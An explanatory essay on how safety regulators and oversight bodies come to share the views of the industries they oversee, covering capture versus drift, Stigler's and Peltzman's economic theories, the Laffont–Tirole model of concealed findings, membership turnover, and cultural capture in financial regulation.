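# How Safety Guardians Come to Share the Views of Those They Oversee

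## What capture and drift mean

A guardian body is a regulator, committee, trust or auditor whose job is to put safety ahead of the interests of those it oversees. Examples include government regulators of dangerous industries, safety committees in hospitals and laboratories, and the trustees whom a few AI companies have given a say in how they run. Such a body often starts with members chosen for their caution or independence. Some years later it may judge risk much as the industry does, with members who accept the industry's estimate of how likely an accident is and find outside critics alarmist. This can happen without a change in the law or a bribe, and the members may sincerely believe that they are doing the job they took on.

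In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, then a young federal regulator of railroads. Olney wrote that the older such a commission got, the more it would incline to "the business and railroad view of things", and that in the meantime it would satisfy the public's demand for supervision. Scholars have often quoted his letter as evidence that railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the standard modern collection on the subject, point out that the letter shows only what one interested observer predicted, and that whether the commission fulfilled the prediction is a separate question.

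Two processes could make a prediction like Olney's come true. Capture happens when an industry's own efforts steadily shift a guardian body's decisions towards the industry and away from the public. Drift is a gradual loss of caution or independence that can happen without anyone intending it. It can come from turnover among the members, from habit, or from a long run without accidents that makes old precautions look excessive. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because both end with a guardian body that requires less of the industry than it once did. But they need different remedies. A ban on gifts, for example, would not help a committee that has become less cautious after a long run of good luck.

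Economic capture works through material interests such as money, political support or future jobs. Cultural capture works without payment, through shared identity, status and social ties. Writers who want to stress shared beliefs call it cognitive capture.

### Bribery, weak powers and honest agreement

Bribery, the crime of paying for a decision, can contribute to capture but is seldom necessary for it. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of the same collection, judge that outright purchase of influence is probably the exception in the United States, and that tacit bargains over campaign contributions or later jobs are far more typical. Even a tacit bargain may be unnecessary. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, describes cultural capture as a way to reach the same outcomes without corruption, and admits that the hard part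 was distinguishing it from ideology, in which regulators act on their own views about the world.

A guardian body may also fail because it lacks the means to do better. Shapiro (2012) observes in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* that an agency handing out favours written into its statute is only carrying out a defective mandate. The Regulatory Review's *Old and New Capture* describes agencies that typically need four to eight years or longer to issue a significant rule, because they have too little money and too many procedural steps, and treats this as a new form of capture. That usage blurs the distinction between an agency whose members favour the industry and one that lacks resources. If an industry persuaded legislators to underfund an agency, the industry captured the legislature, and the agency's own members may be as strict as ever. A rough test is whether different members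 with the same powers and budget would have made the same decisions. If so, the fault lies in the powers or the budget.

Honest agreement is the hardest case to distinguish from capture, because a guardian body that sides with industry is sometimes right. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. Later writers commonly attributed this to quiet pressure from existing stations that wanted to keep competitors out, but Moss and Jonathan Decker checked the historical record and found essentially no evidence of such pressure. The decision did benefit existing stations, but Moss and Carpenter recount that every major interest group supported it, including listeners and manufacturers, because it kept costs down and protected reception.

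### Strong and weak capture

Carpenter and Moss define regulatory capture as a result or process in which regulation, on paper or in practice, repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". The definition covers decisions that are too strict as well as too lax. In the older economic theory associated with George Stigler, firms wanted regulation because it shut out rivals. Carpenter and Moss think firms now more often want less regulation, and they call it corrosive capture when firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Corrosive capture is nearly always the relevant kind for safety bodies.

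Moss and Carpenter also insist that capture comes in degrees. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation. Weak capture makes regulation less useful than it could be, but still a net benefit. In their formula, B is a regulation's benefits, K is its costs and C is the loss that capture causes. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if B − K reaches some cut-off, which can be zero. Capture is strong when B − K − C falls below that cut-off.

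Some invented figures illustrate the difference between weak and strong capture. A rule brings benefits of 100 at a cost of 60, so its surplus is 40. If industry influence destroys 15 of that, 25 remains and the capture is weak. If influence destroys 50, the rule does net harm of 10 and the capture is strong. A second rule has the same benefits but costs 95, so its surplus is only 5. A loss of 10 would make the capture strong, even though the industry influenced this rule less than it influenced the first one in the weak case. The degree of industry influence and the resulting harm are therefore separate measurements, though Moss and Carpenter expect them to go together in practice. They suspect that some weak capture is nearly everywhere and that strong capture is rare.

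The remedy depends on whether capture is strong or weak. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, notes that strong capture might justify abolishing an agency, whereas weak capture calls for changes to its design or to how courts review it. A safety body could also be replaced with one that will impose the constraints, an option Carpenter and Moss raise for strong corrosive capture. Olney's letter suggests how a feeble safety regulator could be worse than none, since its existence reassures a public that would otherwise demand something better.

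The same issue is central to current arguments over AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public from AI may expose it to capture, a subtler and more lasting danger. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes capture among its reasons for opposing a central government regulator, and adds that the process "need not be a corrupt one". The risk is real, but a risk of weak capture is a reason to build a regulator carefully. It counts against having a regulator only if another arrangement would better resist the same pressure. Engstrom doubts that such arrangements are easy to find, arguing that the conditions that favour organised industries before agencies tend to favour them before legislatures and courts too.

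### What a proof of capture requires

On Carpenter and Moss's standard, anyone who alleges capture should establish three things:

1. What the public interest required. The account has to be specific enough that evidence or argument could overturn it.
2. A shift in policy away from that public interest and towards the industry's.
3. Deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

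The first requirement is hard to apply because, as Engstrom says, it depends on what regulation would have looked like without the industry's influence. Almost any policy can be defended as serving the public interest. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests judging by the purposes that a legislature wrote into law and that courts have upheld. That works tolerably for a government agency, but a company's safety committee has no statute behind it, and its charter is probably the nearest substitute. In a new field, the goals may not be settled. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024, which produced 14 distinct goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, and no other goal came close.

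For the second requirement, much depends on which decisions an investigator examines. Engstrom thinks rulemaking in the United States is fairly well protected, because agencies must follow a procedure that brings some openness and lets competing groups take part. He worries more about small decisions that outsiders rarely see, such as whether to bring an enforcement case. A guardian body could stop applying its rules without repealing any of them.

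Most accusations fail on the third requirement. Carpenter and Moss complain that writers often supply a motive and stop there, when an industry might equally gain from coincidence, mistakes, "bureaucratic drift", or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public. The American case they consider closest to fully proven is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business until its abolition. Critics openly described the Board as captured in Senate hearings in 1975, but Carpenter and Moss say that proof that the airlines' own actions caused the policy remains elusive. They apply the same test to cultural capture, counting a change in the intellectual climate only if firms worked to bring it about for their own benefit and the public lost by it.

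Others set a lower bar for capture. Shapiro would presume it whenever an agency consistently adopts the policies that regulated firms favour, unless the agency or the firms can show that the agency did the best it could under its mandate. He reasons that most protective statutes ask for as much safety as is reasonable, while firms usually want as little regulation as they can get, so constant agreement between them is suspicious. Wei and colleagues drop the separate test of intent and require only that industry influence lead to a policy outcome against the public interest. Doole, Stephens and Bertram, writing in New Zealand, go further and treat capture as a risk present throughout a regulatory system.

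These standards suit different purposes. Somebody who wants to condemn or abolish an existing body should meet something like Carpenter and Moss's test, which they concede may miss real cases. Somebody designing a new body doesn't need proof of intent, but does need to know where influence could enter. The strict test also excludes drift by definition, although people living near a badly supervised plant are in the same danger whether capture or drift weakened the supervision. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, but many were still uneasy about how much influence it had.

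### Five points of dependence

Influence gets in where the members of a guardian body depend on other people. Five such points recur across very different institutions:

- Who selects the members. An appointing party can settle future decisions without ever pressing a sitting member, by choosing people who already agree with it.
- Who pays them. This includes fees and the body's own budget as well as salaries, and the power to stop paying matters as much as the amount.
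- Who informs them. Information dependence is a guardian body's reliance on the overseen party for the facts it needs to judge that party.
- Whom they mix with. ProMarket summarises Kwak's view that regulators lean towards positions held by people they see as part of their own group, by people of higher status, and by people they know socially.
- Where they work next. The revolving door is the movement of people between a guardian body and the industry it oversees, in either direction, and a likely future employer can affect a decision without making any offer.

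*Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (The Regulatory Review, 2016) gives a list that overlaps with this one. Two officials of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, wrote it after a study in which 48 regulators took part. It names finances, staff behaviour, the appointment and removal of leaders, and dealings with industry among the entry points for undue influence, and adds the political calendar. It also argues that a regulator inside a ministry can be more independent in practice than a legally separate one, so a statute declaring a body independent is weak evidence that it is.

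None of the five points is corrupt in itself. Somebody has to choose and pay the members, and an inspector who refused all information from the plant would be useless. Moss and Carpenter draw on work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who shows that in complex fields even a regulator pursuing the public interest may have to rely on industry expertise in ways that favour industry. He also shows that this may be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

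### Drift without a change of mind

Selection can change a body's judgement even if no member's opinion changes. Suppose the five members of a safety board score 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 for caution on a ten-point scale (the numbers are invented), giving a mean of 7. If the member who scores 9 retires and a newcomer who scores 5 replaces her, the mean falls to 6.2.

Decisions can change more sharply than the mean does. Suppose each member votes to stop a risky test only if her score is 7 or higher. The old board would have stopped the test by three votes to two, and the new board allows it by the same margin. If the member who scores 8 then leaves and another 5 arrives, the mean drops to 5.6. Nobody has changed her mind at any stage. The same numbers could result from drift, if the appointing official picked the newcomers for ordinary reasons, or from what looks like capture, if the industry lobbied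 for them because of their views.

Someone who knows only the board's average cannot distinguish this from a board whose five members each softened by 0.8 of a point. Telling the two apart requires following individuals, and the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee offers an unusually long record. *Perceived FOMC* (Bordo and Istrefi, 2018) uses a classification of the 130 people who served on the committee between 1960 and 2015. The classification draws on about 20,000 newspaper articles and reports, and separates "hawks", who give priority to fighting inflation, from "doves", who give priority to growth and employment. Observers saw 69% of members as keeping the same leaning for their whole tenure and 24% as switching; the remaining 7% could not be classified. From 1987 to 2007, interest rates were higher when the committee was more hawkish, other things equal. The Shadow Open Market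 Committee (2018), in a paper on the same data, attributes shifts in the balance between hawks and doves to the rotation of voting seats, turnover and swings in preferences.

Setting interest rates is a different task from overseeing a dangerous industry, and a newspaper label is a perception, though this one matches the rates that members argued for in private. With those reservations, the figures make turnover a serious possible explanation whenever a committee's outlook changes. Members also change their minds often enough that nobody should rule that out.

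Turnover could shift a group's views in any direction. A 5 could retire and a 9 could replace him. But organisational psychologists have a reason to expect turnover to make staff more alike. People apply to organisations that resemble them, organisations pick people who resemble their existing staff, and misfits leave. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) traces this argument to Benjamin Schneider. In-Sue Oh and colleagues tested it on employees of three South Korean companies, in manufacturing, banking and pharmaceuticals. Fox School of Business' *Do Birds of a Feather Fly to Work Together?* reports that staff grew more alike over time, and that the choice of recruits contributed more to this than either applications or departures. The study measured five broad personality traits, not opinions about risk, and extraversion accounted for most of the growing likeness.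 Still, if a guardian body's most cautious member is also its odd one out, there is some reason to expect that she will leave early and that her successor will be more like the rest.

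## Economic theories of why industries win over their regulators

Political scientists had a theory of capture before economists did. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*, Bernstein (1955) described American regulatory commissions as passing through a life cycle of gestation, youth, maturity and old age. Public anger at an industry leads legislators to create a commission, and the first commissioners work energetically. Then the public loses interest, the commissioners fall back on routine, and in old age the commission mostly protects the firms it was created to restrain. Bernstein's account attributes much of this drift to habit and inattention.

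Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, objected that the life cycle theory described a pattern without explaining it. It did not explain why an industry strong enough to take over an agency could not stop the legislature from creating it, or why firms should win control when their customers also have a lot at stake. Posner also doubted that the theory fit the history. Railroads had supported the 1887 law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because price discrimination was undermining their cartels, and some later amendments were harder on them than the original law. He added that a life cycle could arise without any effort from the industry, because legislators watch a new agency closely when they have just taken up the problem it deals with, and stop watching as other business piles up.

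### Stigler's market for regulation

The central thesis of *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) is that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which then works mainly to the industry's advantage. The economist George Stigler treated regulation as a product, and asked what an industry would want to buy from the state and why the state would sell it.

The state has the legal power to coerce, which no firm has. Stigler listed four ways an industry could profit from this power. The state can give the industry money. It can keep out new competitors. It can hold back substitutes for the industry's product and encourage goods that people buy alongside it (butter producers would like less margarine and more bread). And it can fix prices, so the firms don't have to police a cartel themselves.

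Stigler thought an industry with political power would usually rather control entry than receive a subsidy, because new firms would enter to share the money. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and that federal control over insurance for new banks had cut entry into commercial banking by 60%. Posner was not convinced by the argument about subsidies, because a government could limit them to firms that already existed on a given date.

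Voters have little reason to fight rules that favor an industry when each of them loses only a small amount. Stigler's example was the US quota on imported oil. He said it cost Americans $5 billion or more a year in higher prices, though the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. Spread over roughly 200 million people, $5 billion comes to about $25 each. Hardly anyone will study oil policy to save $25, and those who did would still have only an occasional vote, which they must also use to express their views on schools, taxes and everything else. An oil company with millions at stake has good reason to hire people to work only on the quota.

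Politicians respond to the same imbalance. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries angers ten wealthy groups and gets little thanks from a public that didn't notice. Stigler concluded that an industry obtains regulation by giving a political party the two things it needs, votes and resources, including campaign contributions, fundraising and jobs for party workers. He did not think every large industry gets all it wants. Firms have to share the costs of lobbying, and each is tempted to let the others pay. Regulation also brings delay, gives small firms more influence than they would have in the market, and lets outsiders into the industry's affairs.

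#### The trucking and licensing data

Stigler tested the theory on two sets of American state laws. The first was limits on the weight of trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railroads. He found that states set higher limits where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (trucks competed with railroads mainly over short distances), and where the roads were better. All three relationships were statistically significant. He also noted that Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to a payload of 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one and so did not compete with the railroad. This difference is hard to explain as a way to protect roads.

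The second test was weaker. Stigler looked at the year each state first licensed various occupations, such as barbers and veterinarians, expecting that large occupations concentrated in cities would organise more easily and be licensed sooner. When he pooled the occupations, those concentrated in cities tended to be licensed earlier, but size had no reliable effect. More than half of the estimates for separate occupations were not statistically significant, and he admitted that the results were not robust.

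Both patterns could also come from rules that served the public. Following Daniel Carpenter, Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that rail hauls may be longer in thinly populated states, where heavy trucks also endanger fewer people. Licensing may have come first to places with many practitioners and customers because a check on quality did the most good there. So we cannot tell from the regressions whether a state served the railroads or road users. The payload rule in Texas and Louisiana seems only to favour the railroads, but it is one rule in two states.

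### Why the industry rarely gets everything

Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman turned the argument into mathematics and came out with a different conclusion. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, assumed that a regulator wants the largest possible political majority, M:

M = n × f − (N − n) × h

Here N is the number of voters and n is the number who gain from the regulator's decision. The term f is the net probability that someone who gains will support the regulator, and h is the net probability that someone who loses will oppose the regulator.

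Suppose, using invented numbers, that a decision benefits 20,000 people out of a million, and that 60% of them respond with support, which gains the regulator 12,000 votes. If 1% of the other 980,000 people are annoyed enough to oppose the regulator, it loses 9,800 votes and still comes out ahead. If the figure rises to 2%, it loses 19,600 votes, more than it gained. A regulator can therefore favour an industry for years and then turn on it after a small change in public attention, such as a bad accident might produce.

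Peltzman then let the regulator choose a price, p, instead of a group to favour. Customers dislike a higher price, while the firms like higher profits, π. The regulator does best where

M<sub>π</sub> = −M<sub>p</sub> ÷ π<sub>p</sub>

M<sub>π</sub> is the support gained from one more dollar of profit, −M<sub>p</sub> is the support gained by taking a dollar off the price, and π<sub>p</sub> is the profit lost by that price cut. In words, the regulator keeps cutting the price until a cut that lowers profit by one dollar wins as much support from customers as it loses from the firms.

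As long as customers react at all, the regulator will therefore set a price below the one that maximises profit, a consequence Stigler had mentioned only in passing. The profit curve is flat at its maximum, so a small price cut costs the firms almost nothing. Suppose a monopoly earns 1,600 at its preferred price of 60, 1,500 at a price of 50 and 1,200 at a price of 40. The regulator gains one unit of support for each unit of profit and loses 20 for each unit on the price. Support is then 400 at the monopoly's price, 500 at a price of 50, and 400 again at a price of 40. The regulator picks 50, so the firm publicly loses the dispute over price but keeps about 94% of its profit.

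An agency's concessions to the public or favours to the industry are not enough to show whether the industry controls it. Peltzman thought that a regulator would serve producers alone only if consumers put up no opposition at the margin. He also expected regulation to lean towards producers in depressions and towards consumers in booms. This fits Moss and Carpenter's suspicion that weak capture is common and strong capture rare, but Peltzman's model does not determine how large the industry's share will be, because that depends on how strongly each side reacts.

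Capture can be reversed, unlike the ageing Bernstein described. In Weingast's (1978) model, producers dominate an agency once the wider public stops voting on the issue, but public interest can later revive the agency. Peltzman describes a similar reversal that he witnessed in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues. In 1970–71 he was on the staff of President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers and worked on a plan to bring more competition into trucking and railroads. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, called a meeting, explained that most members had truckers and a branch of the truckers' union in their districts, and had the plan killed. A few years later Ford was president, inflation was high, and the government was paying to keep a bankrupt railroad running. He told his advisers to make the same reform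 their highest priority, and within five years Congress had passed everything on the 1971 list.

### A regulator that can hide what it finds

Stigler and Peltzman wrote as if one official both made the rules and enforced them. Most guardian bodies answer to a legislature, a minister, a company's board or some other superior, and have influence because they know things it does not. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole based a model on this difference in knowledge. They first released it as a working paper, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988), and published it in a journal in 1991.

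The model has a principal (Congress), a supervisor (the agency) and a firm. The firm is either efficient or inefficient, and only the firm knows which. Congress needs the firm's output, so it has to offer enough money to keep even an inefficient firm in business. An efficient firm can then pretend to be inefficient and keep the extra money, which is the firm's stake.

The agency investigates whether the firm is efficient and may or may not find proof. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide what it finds and report that the search failed. If the agency reports that the firm is efficient, Congress cuts the payment and the firm's extra profit disappears. The firm would therefore pay up to the full amount of that profit for the agency's silence.

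An industry can reward its regulators without bribing them. Laffont and Tirole listed later jobs, political contributions, friendly personal relationships and restraint in criticising the agency. Posner had noticed that the prospect of private jobs could also make staff stricter, because a reputation for laxity would hurt their chances of being hired. Career records are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

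All these side payments are wasteful. A bribe carries legal risk, an official would rather have the money spent on an expensive dinner than the dinner itself, and acting against the public interest may trouble the official's conscience. Laffont and Tirole model this by assuming that a benefit worth $1 to the agency costs the firm $(1 + λ), where λ is the extra cost of making side payments.

#### The condition for preventing a deal

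Let S be the firm's stake, and let R be the extra reward that the agency receives from Congress for reporting what it found. An agency that stays silent loses R, so the firm has to make up at least that much. Doing so costs the firm (1 + λ) × R. The deal is not worth making if this is at least as large as the stake:

(1 + λ) × R ≥ S

Dividing both sides by (1 + λ) gives the smallest reward that will prevent a deal:

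R ≥ S ÷ (1 + λ)

Suppose the firm's stake is 100 and the side-payment cost is 0.25, so that each unit of benefit to the agency costs the firm 1.25. Congress must then offer the agency a reward of at least 100 ÷ 1.25 = 80 for reporting the proof. If Congress offers only 70, the firm can give the agency benefits worth 75, at a cost of 93.75, to withhold the proof. This leaves the agency better off by 5 and the firm by 6.25. If the reward is 80, the firm would have to spend its entire stake to match Congress's offer.

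Congress can respond by raising the reward or shrinking the stake. If it halves the stake to 50, a reward of 40 is enough. Laws that make side payments harder also help. Raising λ from 0.25 to 1 lowers the reward needed for a stake of 100 to 50. In the model, though, the law and other outside circumstances fix λ, so Congress cannot change it.

Congress uses both remedies, because rewards cost public money. It shrinks the stake by paying the firm on terms closer to simple reimbursement of its costs, so that an efficient firm gains less by passing as inefficient. The firm then has less reason to cut costs, and in some cases output falls and the price rises. No bribe is paid in this solution, but the possibility of one has still made regulation worse, and counting the bribes that investigators discover would miss this damage.

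In a safety setting, the proof might be a crack in a pressure vessel that would cost 100 to repair. If there is an even chance that a second inspector will find the crack and report it anyway, the first inspector's silence is worth only about 50 to the firm. In a companion paper subtitled *Regulatory Institutions*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) explored a related idea by letting advocacy groups challenge the proposal of a regulator who may have sided with the industry.

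The model also changes who can be expected to capture an agency. For Stigler, the side with more at stake and lower organising costs tends to win. Laffont and Tirole add that an agency's only discretion is to hide information, so a group has more power if it gains from concealment. People living near a polluting factory want Congress to know how cheaply the factory could clean up, so they would not pay the agency to hide that, though the owners might. But residents can also gain from concealment. If pollution rises with output, they may want the agency to hide proof that the factory is inefficient. When Congress is left in doubt, it gives an inefficient factory less reason to cut its costs and accepts less output from it as a result.

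The model generously assumes that Congress is honest and that the agency's chance of finding proof is fixed, so it leaves out inspectors who avoid trouble by not looking very hard. It also assumes that Congress can set the reward for reporting. In many real organisations that reward is probably negative, because a person who reports a hazard causes delay and makes enemies. A firm need not offer anything for silence if speaking up already harms the person who does it. Stigler had made much the same point about the Interstate Commerce Commission. He thought preaching to the commissioners was useless, and that changing the commission would require different political support and rewards that did not depend on what the commissioners did for the railroads.

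### From prices and entry to safety

Most of this theory grew out of the regulation of prices and market entry. The Cato Institute has published a distinction between this economic regulation, which usually covers the rates and services of one industry, and social regulation, which specifies what a product must be like or the conditions in which people make it. Safety rules are social regulation. An airline could make money if a regulator banned cheap tickets, but it is less obvious how a factory would make money if a regulator required guard rails.

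The argument about concentrated and dispersed interests also applies to safety regulation. It may even be stronger there, because the people whom an accident will hurt do not know in advance who they are and can hardly organise. But the industry usually wants corrosive capture rather than protection from rivals. Peltzman's reasoning about the flat top of the profit curve should apply too. The first few precautions cost a firm little and please the public a good deal, so even a friendly regulator will insist on some. A regulator is more likely to give way on the expensive ones.

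The theory does badly at explaining why safety rules exist. Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulation at the White House from 2009 to 2012, makes this criticism in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, where he calls Stigler's claim about regulation in general "a kind of fairy tale". He cites the 2014 rule that required rear-view cameras in new cars. Officials expected it to cost more than $600 million a year, and car companies strenuously opposed it, so nobody could sensibly say that the industry had acquired it.

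In the same collection Peltzman concedes much of this. Industries have opposed too many new regulations for Stigler to be right about how regulation begins, and Peltzman thinks economists still lack a good theory of why it begins and ends. He defends the theory as an account of what happens once an agency exists, when the industry learns how to deal with the agency and usually has a prominent part in what it does. That narrower claim matters most for guardian bodies, because a safety committee that a company accepted reluctantly after a disaster could still end up serving the company.

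#### Strict rules that burden rivals

An industry, or at least its largest firms, may also want strict safety rules. Suppose a new testing requirement costs every firm $10 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company with sales of $1 billion, but half of revenue for a competitor with sales of $20 million. If enough small competitors leave the market, the large company could gain more than it spends on the tests.

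Susan Dudley, another former head of federal regulatory review, suggests that this kind of motive may explain why car manufacturers stood with President Obama in 2009 to endorse tighter fuel-economy standards. The standards helped fend off differing state rules and foreign competitors. She cites the economist Bruce Yandle's example of Baptists who campaign openly for a ban on Sunday liquor sales and bootleggers who quietly support it because it is good for business. Lancieri and colleagues also mention Hewlett Packard, which pushed for stricter environmental controls to raise its rivals' costs.

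The same rule can be lax for existing firms and strict for new ones. Carrigan and Coglianese note that exempting existing firms from a new requirement raises newcomers' relative costs. In a safety rule, this would exempt the oldest and perhaps most dangerous plants while making safer ones expensive to build.

A large firm's support for a strict rule does not prove capture, however. Sunstein observes that a rule some companies want for selfish reasons may still do more good than harm, and that the way to find out is to examine its costs and benefits. An advantage for large firms also does not show that they designed the rule. Carpenter points out that established drug companies stood to benefit from the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962, but fought both "tooth and nail". He has also shown mathematically how a neutral regulator could end up favouring older firms, because it has more data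 on them and so is less uncertain about their products. The big companies would get quicker approvals, and an outsider might well suspect a deal.

Carpenter criticizes a habit of reasoning that he finds in Stigler, who wrote in 1975 that one should deduce a policy's true purpose from its actual effects. It seems better to ask whether a rule reduces the danger, whether a cheaper rule would reduce it equally well, and whether there is any safety reason for the exemptions.

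### How much of the economic theory survives

Posner preferred the economic theory to its competitors but called it so "spongy" that almost any observation could fit. A defender can explain favourable regulation in an industry with few firms by saying that they organise easily, and in an industry with thousands of firms by saying that they have many votes. Posner had once thought that the theory clearly predicted favourable regulation for industries with few firms and many employees, since these could combine easy organisation with voting power. But the car industry, the obvious example, had failed to prevent safety and emission controls.

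Posner also objected that researchers had studied trucking, airlines and railroads because, before close study, those cases seemed likely to fit the theory. Nobody had drawn a random sample of recent economic laws and checked how many the theory could explain. He knew of only three studies that tested the economic theory itself, rather than the looser idea that interest groups matter, and thought only Stigler's work on truck weights clearly supported it.

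In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the United States deregulated airlines, trucking, natural gas and telecommunications, removing the kind of barriers to entry that Stigler expected industries to defend. Carrigan and Coglianese think Stigler foresaw neither this nor the wave of consumer and environmental regulation that industry opposed. They also fault him for overstating the power of business and for failing to distinguish legislators from agency officials.

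Later interest-group theory answers several of these points. In Peltzman's version, other groups can win and an industry's share shrinks when the public pays attention, so neither deregulation nor car safety rules refute it. Laffont and Tirole separate the agency from the legislature. But Peltzman's theory allows any group to prevail, depending on how strongly the others react. Unless somebody measures those reactions beforehand, it comes close to what Posner complained of, a theory that can fit almost any outcome. Laffont and Tirole's condition is more definite because it specifies three quantities and how they combine, but an outsider can seldom observe a firm's stake in an inspector's silence or the cost of a discreet favour.

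The economic theory is therefore more useful for designing a guardian body than for proving that an existing one has been captured. A designer can ask what a member would lose by reporting bad news and what the firm would gain from her silence, and can change either amount without knowing whether any member has already kept quiet.

Another objection, reported by Carrigan and Coglianese, is that these models allow officials only a narrow range of selfish motives, when many people enter public service because they believe in an agency's mission. In Sunstein's experience, officials issued rules mostly because they thought the rules would do more good than harm. He was more interested in how they had come to think so, and used the term "epistemic capture" for officials who have heard only part of the truth and believe it sincerely. Such an official is not withholding information and would turn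 down a side payment, so raising the reward for reporting or shrinking the firm's stake would not change what she reports.

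## Theory, interviews and surveys on cultural capture

An official can come to see risks as an industry does without expecting anything in return. Much of her job is judging technical claims that she cannot check herself, so she has to decide whom to believe. If she more readily believes people she resembles, admires or sees every week, and most of them work in the industry, she will probably come to share its view of a risk, even if she listens to the arguments in good faith.

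The economist Willem Buiter, a former member of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, called this "cognitive regulatory capture" when he addressed central bankers at the Federal Reserve's yearly Jackson Hole conference in August 2008, about three weeks before Lehman Brothers failed. He argued that the Fed had taken on Wall Street's aims and fears "as if by osmosis", without any buying, bribing or blackmail, in a passage reproduced in Varma's *Buiter on the central banks*. The Wall Street Journal reported that few participants seemed to agree, according to Tax Justice Network's *Fireworks at Jackson Hole* (2008). Buiter had been making similar complaints for a year. In Naked Capitalism's *Willem Buiter on How Central Bankers Are Co-Opted* (2007), he objects that central banks pay too much attention to short-run movements in asset prices.

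As evidence, Buiter cited the Fed's part in the 1998 rescue of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management and its emergency interest rate cut in January 2008, after share prices fell. He also criticised the Fed's August 2007 decision to lower the rate on its loans to banks from 6.25% to 5.75%. On a one-month loan of $1 billion, that saves a bank roughly $417,000. Buiter thought that no American bank's survival depended on the difference, and that the cut was therefore simply a transfer from taxpayers to bank shareholders.

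But decisions are weak evidence of what officials were thinking. A central banker who feared a recession might have cut rates in January 2008 for that reason alone, and Buiter himself considered some of the Fed's crisis lending helpful.

### Identity, status and relationships

Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, attributed officials' absorption of industry views to group identity, status and relationships. A bank's lawyer might influence an official in all three ways if they went to the same law school, the lawyer earns several times as much, and their children are at school together. Each can also work alone. An official who sees herself firmly as a civil servant on the other side from the bank might still find it awkward to be harsh with someone she meets at the school gate.

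Group identity affects whom an official trusts and what she thinks her job is. Before 2008, none of the four main federal bank regulators in the United States had consumer protection as its primary task. Kwak argues that few people therefore became bank regulators to protect consumers, and that most saw themselves as stewards of an efficient financial system or identified with the bankers.

He illustrates the difference with a 1990s lawsuit in which a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. While the case was in the courts, Citibank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. This left the bank subject only to the law of South Dakota, where it had based its card business, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favour. Even if two officials both wanted ordinary people to be better off,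 one who saw her job as keeping markets efficient would readily accept that freeing banks from fifty states' rules makes credit cheaper, while one who saw it as defending customers might want more proof.

Status matters most where officials cannot judge an argument themselves. Before the crisis, regulators had to decide whether banks could calculate their own capital requirements (the cushion that absorbs losses) with value-at-risk models, which estimate statistically how much a bank is likely to lose. The old rules treated every mortgage as half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. The new method was untested in practice, but famous economists supported it, and an official who could not follow the mathematics had some reason to trust a Nobel laureate. Kwak adds that subscribing to the latest financial theory brought prestige, at a time when finance was glamorous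 enough to attract 40% of the Princeton seniors who went straight into work.

Relationships influence regulators because people want to stay on good terms with those they will meet again. Kwak told ProMarket that in the 2000s financial lobbyists and regulators were socially the same people, who had gone to the same schools and knew each other. The economist Joseph Stiglitz explained regulators' mistakes before the crisis in a similar way, saying that people who spend their time with bankers come to think that what is good for Wall Street is good for America. The material reward can be trivial. After a 2009 meeting with US Treasury officials, where the Treasury gave its guests cookies, the blogger Steve Randy Waldman wrote that he had left with more sympathy for the officials and described himself as "corrupted, a little".

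Consumer groups can form relationships with regulators too, but they seldom have the staff to visit an agency month after month. In early 2011 Gary Gensler, then chair of the US derivatives regulator, said that probably more than 90% of its 475 meetings over the previous five months had been with large institutions or corporations.

The revolving door could strengthen these influences even among officials who never plan to use it, since the lobbyists they meet may be recent colleagues. *Leave the Door Open?* (Eckstein, Granov and Shillo, 2026) notes that cultural capture is still one of the critics' main charges against the revolving door.

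Cultural influence can also make it easier for officials to pursue their material interests. An official who hopes for a job at a bank would be uncomfortable believing that banks harm people, but if she comes to believe that free markets help people, she can favour the banks with a clear conscience. Kwak expects industries to rely more on cultural influence as bribery and its legal equivalents become harder. He thinks its effects may also last longer, because a better offer would not change the mind of an official who sincerely agrees with the industry.

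People have always had friends and looked up to the rich, so these mechanisms cannot by themselves explain why American regulators became so accommodating in the two decades before the crisis. Kwak argues that the mechanisms became more powerful because financial products got harder to understand, lobbying increased, and the gap between bankers' and officials' pay widened. He also grants that academic finance seemed to support deregulation, and that presidents from Ronald Reagan onwards appointed officials who already favoured it, so the industry did not need to win them over.

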